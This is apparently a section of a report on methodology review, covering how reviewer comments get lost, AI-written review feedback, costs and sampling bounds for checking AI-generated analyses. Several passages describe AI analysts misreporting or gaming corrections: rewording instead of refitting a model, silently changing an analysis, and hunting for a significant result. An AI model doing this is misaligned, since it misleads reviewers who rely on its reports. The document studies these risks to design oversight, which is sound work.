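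The estimate is crude because nobody scored the manuscripts as submitted, and other reviewers may have prompted some of the corrections. It also counts every fault equally and assumes that authors who refused a change were wrong. But the results are more believable because the methodology reviewers helped design the study and the results were unflattering to them.

A smaller journal, the *Croatian Medical Journal*, had a similar experience after it appointed a statistical editor in 1996. Lukic, Marusic and Marusic told the same Peer Review Congress that over the next few years the editor reviewed 30 of the 144 published papers that contained statistics. Two were satisfactory from the start, and the editor's comments improved three more. Another nine would have improved if their authors had followed all the suggestions, so better follow-up could have quadrupled the number of papers that benefited.

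Statistics in the journal as a whole did not improve. They were unsatisfactory in 54% of its papers before the statistical editor's appointment and, according to the abstract, in 53% afterwards. (The abstract also gives the later figure as 91 of 144, which is 63%, so one of the numbers is wrong.) The main reason was probably that most papers never reached the statistical editor, but Lukic and colleagues also recommended strict monitoring of revised manuscripts.

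### How the comments got lost

Hardwicke and Goodman report that methodology review at *Annals* measurably improved statistical quality, but they also describe four ways in which flagged errors still reached print. In all four, the editor responsible for the decision had not followed up. Neither their report nor the conference abstract gives the frequency of each.

| How the error survived | What a journal can do | What an organisation with an AI analyst can do |
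|---|---|---|
| The authors said they had fixed it but had not | Send the revision to the same reviewer | Compare the old and new code and output |
| Nobody passed the comment on to the authors | Number the comments and check that all of them arrive | Have a program match the reviewer's list with the list the AI received |
| The authors ignored the comment | Require a reply to every number | Block the report while any finding is open |
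| The authors disputed the comment and nobody judged the dispute | Have an editor who understands statistics decide | Name a person in advance who will decide from the code and data |

Some of these remedies are old. In a survey of medical journals that Altman summarises, George recommended that statistical reviewers see the revised manuscript, or at least have the option to do so. In Hardwicke and Goodman's survey, 72% of the journals that regularly used statistical review always or usually arranged this.

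Disputes are harder to handle because the reviewer may be wrong. Hardwicke and Goodman point out that an editor without a statistician on staff may not know whether a reviewer's request is reasonable, and that the authors may have their own statistician. They suggest that putting methodologists on the editorial board may work best, partly because board members can make sure that others receive the comments and act on them. Of the 71 journals that regularly used statistical review, 56% chose their reviewers from the editorial team.

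*Annals of Emergency Medicine* changed its procedures after the study. Its *Job Description for Decision Editors* (2021) refers editors to a guide called "Working with Your Methodology & Statistics Reviewer" and to another on writing decision letters, so handling the methodology review is part of their job. The journal still has specialists for this work, and its *Annals Decision Editor Classifications* lists a half-time methods and statistics editor who joined in March 2026. Hardwicke and Goodman give no later count of flagged errors, so it isn't clear how well the new procedures work.

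### Authors change the text more readily than the analysis

*Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, a study of accepted manuscripts, found that authors made changes in response to 82% of the comments that called for a response. The rate depended heavily on what the reviewer asked for.

| What the reviewer raised | Comments | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reporting | 28 | 100% |
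| Discussing a limitation | 37 | 97% |
| A problem with the methodology | 31 | 52% |
| An alternative or additional analysis | 43 | 37% |

The authors were not necessarily wrong to refuse, because reviewers sometimes ask for unnecessary analyses, and a fault in the design may be impossible to repair after the data have been collected. When authors declined to change their methods or add an analysis, they explained why more than 86% of the time, but somebody still needed to judge those explanations.

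The overall 82% figure is still a poor measure of whether review corrects an analysis, because it includes spelling and rewording. An organisation should separately count findings that require new code or a new statistical model. Rerunning an analysis is much less work for an AI analyst than for a human author, so the AI has less reason to refuse. But rewording is easier still, and an AI told only to address a comment that the analysis ignores clustering could add that the results "should be interpreted with caution" and leave the model unchanged.

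### Do people act on comments written by an AI?

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised test with thousands of reviewers at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. The test used a system that commented on the reviews, not on the papers, and checked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks.

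Two copies of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions. A third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then checked, among other things, that the suggestions were constructive and did not just repeat the review. The reviewer received the suggestions about an hour after submitting the review and could ignore them. The system is now old, but the experiment mainly measured how people behaved.

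The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive suggestions. Of the 18,946 reviews that did receive them, 26.6% were revised, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system, because 3,521 of the selected reviews (16%) got no suggestions, mostly because they seemed good enough already. Even if none of those were revised, the revision rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, which is 13 percentage points higher than in the control group, so the suggestions clearly led some reviewers to revise their reviews.

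Most reviewers, however, did not revise their reviews. The researchers estimate that reviewers adopted 12,222 of 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5% (the paper prints 17.7%). Those who did revise adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. Reviewers with fewer suggestions adopted a larger share, and those who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise. Neither pattern comes from a randomised comparison, but both are reasons to send a short list while there is still time to act on it.

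Reviewers sometimes adopted the AI's suggestions without much thought. One reviewer had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might work for object detection, and the reviewer pasted its questions into the review word for word. Another reviewer had asked about performance on the language model Llama. When the AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked for Llama 3 instead.

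Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these from reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result describes the more successful cases. Updated reviews grew by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that people who judge reviews are biased by length. Papers whose reviewers were selected for feedback were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference was not significant.

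The experiment measured whether reviews became clearer, not whether anyone corrected an error in a paper. It is still useful for planning, because it shows that if an organisation sends human analysts AI-written comments and leaves the response optional, roughly three out of four will change nothing.

### When the AI makes the correction

An AI analyst will probably read every comment, but its corrections need checking too. In the test on official European statistics, about 30% of the programs that failed at first still failed after a second attempt. In the eye study, the model changed its analysis while fixing a crash and did not mention the change.

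Neither study tested what happens when a reviewer flags a specific statistical error, so neither shows how often AI analysts fix such errors or introduce new ones. An organisation can measure both on its own system by accurately describing each seeded error to the AI, then checking whether the error is gone and whether anything else has changed. Including a few false alarms would also show how often the AI changes something that was right.

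### A record for each finding

One short record per finding can cover the practices that close the gaps at journals. Reviewers at both *Annals* and the *Croatian Medical Journal* made roughly seven comments per paper, so the number of records should be manageable. The example below is for the hypothetical trial with data from both eyes of each patient.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Finding 3, from the statistical reviewer |
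| Error | The t-test treats 200 eyes as independent, but they belong to 100 patients |
| Required change | Average each patient's two eyes and run the same test on the averages |
| Expected effect | 100 rows in the test; the difference stays at 4.4 letters; the standard error rises |
| Rerun | Every script, starting from the original data file |
| Old and new output | Rows 200 → 100; difference 4.4 → 4.4; standard error 2.0 → 2.7; p-value 0.03 → 0.10 |
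| Text to change | The conclusion that the new treatment improves vision significantly more |
| Closed by | The statistical reviewer, with name and date |

The reviewer should fill in the expected effect before the rerun, because that makes an unexpected change much easier to notice. Suppose the patients came from two hospitals that both numbered them from 1. Averaging by patient number would merge different people, and the new output would show fewer than 100 rows. The script would run without errors, and the AI could truthfully report that it had averaged by patient number. A program can compare every number in the old and new output and list those that changed, including any in tables that the correction should not have affected.

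Specifying the required change in advance also prevents the correction from becoming a new search for a significant result. Once the p-value has risen to 0.10, an AI could propose analysing only each patient's better eye, or adjusting for age, to preserve the original conclusion. Either analysis might be defensible elsewhere, but here it would be unplanned.

The person closing a finding needs to be able to mark it as corrected, as a false alarm (with a reason), or as impossible to correct and disclosed in the report. An AI that has to correct every finding may invent a remedy for a problem that can't be fixed, such as a sample size calculation written after the results, or damage a correct analysis to satisfy a mistaken reviewer.

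The AI analyst should not be able to mark a finding as resolved itself, since authors at *Annals* reported corrections they never made. An AI reviewer can do the first comparison, but a person should sign off on any finding that could change the conclusion. Ideally, that person is the reviewer who raised the finding, because they know what their comment meant. If the analyst or its user disputes the finding, someone else with statistical knowledge should decide, because a reviewer is poorly placed to judge an objection to their own criticism.

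## Deciding how much to review: cost, supply and sampling

Following every finding through to a correction takes specialist time, and many medical journals lack enough of it even for a first review.

### How many journals use statistical review

Altman reports that a survey George published in 1985 found that 15% of high-impact medical journals had a policy guaranteeing statistical review for every paper they published. *Statistical reviewing policies of medical journals* (Goodman, Altman and George, 1998) found that about a third of 114 journals had such a policy by the mid-1990s. In Hardwicke and Goodman's 2017 survey, the share was 23%.

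The drop from a third to 23% is probably not a real decline. With samples this small, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The earlier survey also covered only journals that published clinical research, while 19 of the 107 journals in 2017 were of other kinds. Those 19 typically sent only 2% of their articles to a statistical reviewer. The surveys suggest that statistical review spread between 1985 and the mid-1990s and has hardly spread since.

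Even 23% may be too high, because most of the 364 journals approached in 2017 gave no usable answer. If none of those journals used statistical review for every article, the share would fall to 7% (25 of 364). Hardwicke and Goodman also cite a survey of 30 dermatology editors, 24 of whom rarely used statistical review.

Editors at 73% of the 71 journals that regularly used statistical review said that it led to important changes at least half the time. The reported delay was zero at about a quarter of these journals, less than a week at another quarter, one to two weeks at another, and more than two weeks at the rest.

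Finding reviewers is harder. In 2024 Michal Ordak of the Medical University of Warsaw surveyed 141 editors of medical and biomedical journals. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Data verification*, 89.6% of those whose journals used statistical review had trouble recruiting people with enough experience. That percentage seems to represent 69 of 77 editors, so it is less precise than it looks. Editors with recruiting problems may also have been more likely to respond.

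By contrast, the editors Hardwicke and Goodman surveyed expressed little concern about finding reviewers. They work at leading journals, which are the most likely to have money and prestige to offer. The two surveys also asked different questions, and an editor who finds recruiting difficult may still use statistical review just as much. There is little doubt about the shortage, since Altman described one in 1998 and Bennett and colleagues describe one in 2026.

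### What a review costs the reviewer and the author

BMJ Open's job advertisement *Freelance Statistical Reviewer* estimates that reviewing a manuscript takes two to three hours and reviewing the revised version takes another 30 to 60 minutes, for a total of two and a half to four hours per paper.

Of the 71 journals in Hardwicke and Goodman's survey that regularly used statistical review, 55% paid for it. Hardwicke and Goodman did not report how much, but the fees mentioned elsewhere are low. ASRA Pain Medicine's *Reimbursement for Statistical Reviews* (2023) lists a flat fee of $75. In *Contract Fee-for-Service Journal Statistical Reviewer*, Keys (2024) asked other statisticians what they charged. One reported earning $75 per review at one journal and $100 to $125 per article as a statistical editor at another. A second had reviewed for a cancer journal for many years without pay, and a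 third charged $180 an hour for consulting. At that hourly rate, a review and a check of the revision would cost $450 to $720. These are only a handful of replies on a forum, but they suggest that journals get statistical review for much less than its market price. An organisation without a journal's prestige may have to pay the market price.

Higher fees may not attract many more reviewers. Queen's University's *Peer review in the spotlight* describes an experiment in which the journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered some ordinary reviewers $250 per review. Of those offered money, 49.8% accepted, compared with 42.2% of the others. At those rates, for every 100 invitations the journal would pay about 50 people to gain fewer than eight extra reviewers, which is roughly $1,600 per extra reviewer. Statisticians may respond more strongly to money, because they are usually reviewing outside their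 own field and could be doing paid work instead.

Review also takes authors' time. At *Annals of Internal Medicine*, statistical editors review every paper the journal provisionally accepts. For *Authors' Assessment of the Impact and Value of Statistical Review*, Stack, Ludwig and colleagues surveyed authors whose papers appeared there from 2012 to 2016, and 337 of 489 replied. Responding to the statistical editors took considerable effort for 58% of respondents, but 54% thought the improvement was worth the effort and only 10% thought it was not. About a third said their conclusions had improved, compared with just over half for the methods and results sections.

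The survey left out authors whose papers the journal had rejected, and people whose papers have just appeared in a leading journal are likely to be generous about the process. It still shows that the reviewer's hours are only part of the cost. (An AI analyst can do most of the extra work itself, so this part should be smaller for AI-generated analysis.)

### Submissions are growing faster than reviewers' time

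arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, shows what happens when writing becomes faster and checking does not. Its moderators are volunteers who do a much lighter check than a statistical review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Not all of this growth comes from AI, but Boboris names AI tools as one of the causes.

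On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, a rule it describes as a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (Gault, 2026).

Submissions nevertheless reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, but only 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. One month is too short to judge the rule, but the rule can't reduce the total by much if most authors never send more than two papers a month.

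Avasthi (2026) objects that such a cap lets the moderators' spare time determine how much science enters the record each month. This is a fair criticism of a cap that treats good and bad papers alike, but it applies less inside an organisation, where someone will act on the analyses and an unchecked one may do harm. A limit on how many AI-generated analyses each team can submit for review would also make teams choose the ones that matter. But it would encourage them to run the rest unofficially, so the organisation should still log those.

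Specialists can't review everything. Reviewing the 40,363 papers from September at two and a half hours each would take about 100,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 600 people working full time for a month. Many of those papers contain no statistics, so the actual number of hours would be lower, but it would still far exceed what the supply of specialists could cover.

### What an AI review costs

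Most AI reviews cost a few cents to a few dollars. The models tested in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) cost 3 to 22 cents per paper in June 2025. More elaborate systems make many calls to a model and cost more. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports about $1.20 per review, and the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues paid for cost from $0.33 to $2.41.

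A higher price does not guarantee a better review. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and compared general models with two commercial reviewing tools. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Price per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
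| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |

Refine.ink cost almost $9 for each error it found, and GPT-5.5 cost about four cents. But Refine.ink found some errors that the best single model missed, so it may be worth its price for an important analysis. All the systems together found 93 of the errors.

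The price of the AI is a small part of the cost of a review. GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many of them were wrong. If a statistician spends two minutes on each, sorting them takes about an hour and 40 minutes. At $180 an hour, that costs about $300, a thousand times the price of the AI review. An organisation can save more by asking for a short list of findings that could change the conclusion than by choosing a cheaper model. A shorter list may leave out real errors, though, so the organisation should test that version too.

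### Five ways to choose what to review

AI reviews are cheap enough to give every analysis a light review. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review in addition to its human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews took less than a day in total and cost less than $1 per paper. In a voluntary survey, 54% of respondents found them useful and 20% did not. But 49% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered thought the AI had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Light review therefore suits faults that are easy to find, including most contradictory numbers. The danger is that people may assume someone has properly checked an analysis that passed.

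The most established way to save specialists' time is to review late, as *Annals of Internal Medicine* does. In Hardwicke and Goodman's survey, the typical journal accepted 18% of submissions, so reviewing only likely acceptances would cut the number of reviews by about four-fifths. The reviewers then work on papers that people will read. But by that stage everyone else has already spent time on the paper, and one statistician who replied to Keys felt some time pressure as a result.

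For AI-generated analysis, the equivalent is to review only what someone intends to use. This works if people discard most analyses because the questions are not worth answering. But if they discard analyses because the results are disappointing, the reviewer sees a selection of positive findings, as with the NHANES papers, and needs a record of the discarded analyses to judge those findings.

Selecting by risk puts the effort where errors are most likely or would do the most harm. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 analyses and can review 200. It rates 200 as high-risk, and 20% of those contain a serious error, compared with 5% of the other 800. Each group then contains 40 faulty analyses. Reviewers who detect 60% of the faulty analyses they review would find 24 in the high-risk group, but only about 10 in a random sample of 200 from all 1,000.

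That advantage depends on the rating being right, and medical journals have had trouble predicting which papers contain errors. *Anaesthesia*, for example, had this trouble when it requested patient data only from authors already under suspicion. The harm an error would do is usually easier to predict. An analysis that will change patients' treatment deserves a full review even if its method is simple, while an analysis for an internal newsletter probably doesn't need one.

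Reviewing a random sample finds fewer errors than choosing analyses by a good risk rating, but it has two advantages. It shows how common errors are across all the analyses, including those everyone thought were safe. It also gives people a reason to be careful with every analysis, because they can't predict which ones a specialist will read. Random sampling only works if a program draws the sample after the work is finished and nobody can swap out an awkward case.

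The fifth option is to share reviewers. Hardwicke and Goodman propose a central pool of vetted methods reviewers whose reports could go to any journal that receives the paper, so that a rejected paper would not need a new statistical review at the next journal. They suggest research grants could include a standard fee for this. A small version exists in Poland, where a statistics centre at Wroclaw Medical University checks papers for Advances in Clinical and Experimental Medicine.

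A shared pool of reviewers makes review affordable for groups that could not employ a statistician. In an organisation with many AI analysts, the same few reviewers could also notice that different teams had tested 28 predictors of the same disease. But if the reviewers share a mistaken preference, every team will receive the same bad advice.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose specialists review a random sample of 100 analyses and find no serious errors. There may still be some, because the sample may have missed the faulty analyses or the reviewers may have missed the errors.

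Let e be the share of all analyses that contain a serious error, and s the chance that a reviewer notices the error in a faulty analysis. A review of a randomly chosen analysis then finds an error with probability e × s. The chance that n such reviews all find nothing is

(1 − e × s)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of e for which this chance is 5%. If e were any higher, a clean sample would be even less likely. When e × s is small, the expression is close to a simple exponential, and setting it to 5% gives n × e × s ≈ 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05 (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718). The upper bound is therefore

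3 / (n × s).

If reviewers detect 30% of wrong analyses and 100 reviews find no errors, up to 3 / (100 × 0.3), or 10%, of analyses could still be wrong. If they detected every wrong analysis, the bound would be 3%.

| Clean reviews | Reviewers detect 30% | Reviewers detect 60% | Reviewers detect 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
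| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Doubling the detection rate lowers the bound as much as doubling the number of reviews. If a specialist detects 30% of errors in an hour and 60% in two hours, two-hour reviews are as good for estimating the error rate as twice as many one-hour reviews. The longer reviews are better for the people who will use the reviewed analyses.

If the reviewers find errors, the count also needs correcting for the errors they missed. If they find three faulty analyses in a sample of 100 and their detection rate is 30%, about ten were probably faulty. The 95% upper bound on the share of all analyses that are faulty would be about 25%. Someone has to confirm each error first, since false alarms would push the estimate up.

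The formula assumes that the sample is random and that the analyses are independent of each other. If 100 analyses all use the same script to prepare the data, a reviewer who misses a fault in it once will probably miss it every time, so 100 clean reviews provide little more evidence than one. The formula also assumes that nothing has changed since the reviews. If an organisation has switched to a new model, the old sample came from a system it no longer uses.

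### Measuring the detection rate

The bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the detection rate, which an organisation can measure with seeded errors. If reviewers find 15 of 50 seeded errors, the estimate is 30%, but its confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. At a detection rate of 19%, the upper bound after 100 clean reviews would be 16% instead of 10%.

Each analysis in such a test should contain only one seeded error. The formula uses the share of faulty analyses that a reviewer recognises as faulty, and several errors in one analysis would give the reviewer several chances to recognise it. The organisation also needs a reliable record of the errors it seeded, so that none ends up in an analysis someone uses.

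Testing an AI reviewer this way is cheap. Zubeldia and colleagues spent $27 to $35 per source paper on AI calls, which covered inserting 12 errors, running several reviewers and judging their reviews. Human specialists would need 125 hours to review 50 test analyses at two and a half hours each, so it makes sense to spread the seeded errors over several months of their ordinary work.

Choosing realistic errors is harder. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to find that the models caught nearly all of them. To make the test harder, Litvak had to delete information as well as change it. All seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration disclosures and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

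This matters for the formula because s is an average over different kinds of error. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong numbers but never notices a missing disclosure might score 60% overall, yet 1,000 clean reviews by that reviewer would be no evidence that the disclosures were complete. For an error that reviewers never notice, s is zero and the formula gives no upper bound. An organisation should therefore calculate a separate bound for each important kind of error, such as wrong exclusion rules or undisclosed analyses.

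Real errors can supplement the seeded ones. Zhang and Abernethy collected papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv after discovering a serious mistake, and tested whether AI models could identify that mistake in a list of up to five suspected problems. The best model did so for 48% of 245 papers. Most of the papers were in mathematics and physics, and errors that authors noticed themselves may be easier to find than average. An organisation could build a similar collection from mistakes found in its own analyses after release.

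### Dividing a limited budget

Most organisations will need a combination of these methods. Suppose a company produces 1,000 AI-generated analyses a month and has 100 hours of specialist time, enough for 40 reviews of two and a half hours each. An AI reviewer could check all 1,000 for about $1 each, though people would also need time to deal with its findings. The specialists could review the 20 analyses where an error would do the most harm and a random sample of 20 from the rest, drawn after people have corrected the errors the AI found. The company could then use the sample to estimate which errors remain in the analyses that no specialist reviews.

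Twenty reviews a month is a small sample. If the specialists detect 60% of errors, finding none in the first month puts the upper bound on the error rate at 25%, which is nearly useless. After a year with no errors found, the bound would be about 2%, provided the AI analyst and the kind of work had stayed the same. A company that replaces its model every three months never gets the bound below about 8%, so it should take a larger sample just after each change.

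When the random sample reveals an error, the company should correct that analysis and search the stored scripts of all its other analyses for the same error, because the others may contain it too. In the eye study, seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan made the same boundary error. Once somebody knows what to look for, a program can often do the search in minutes.
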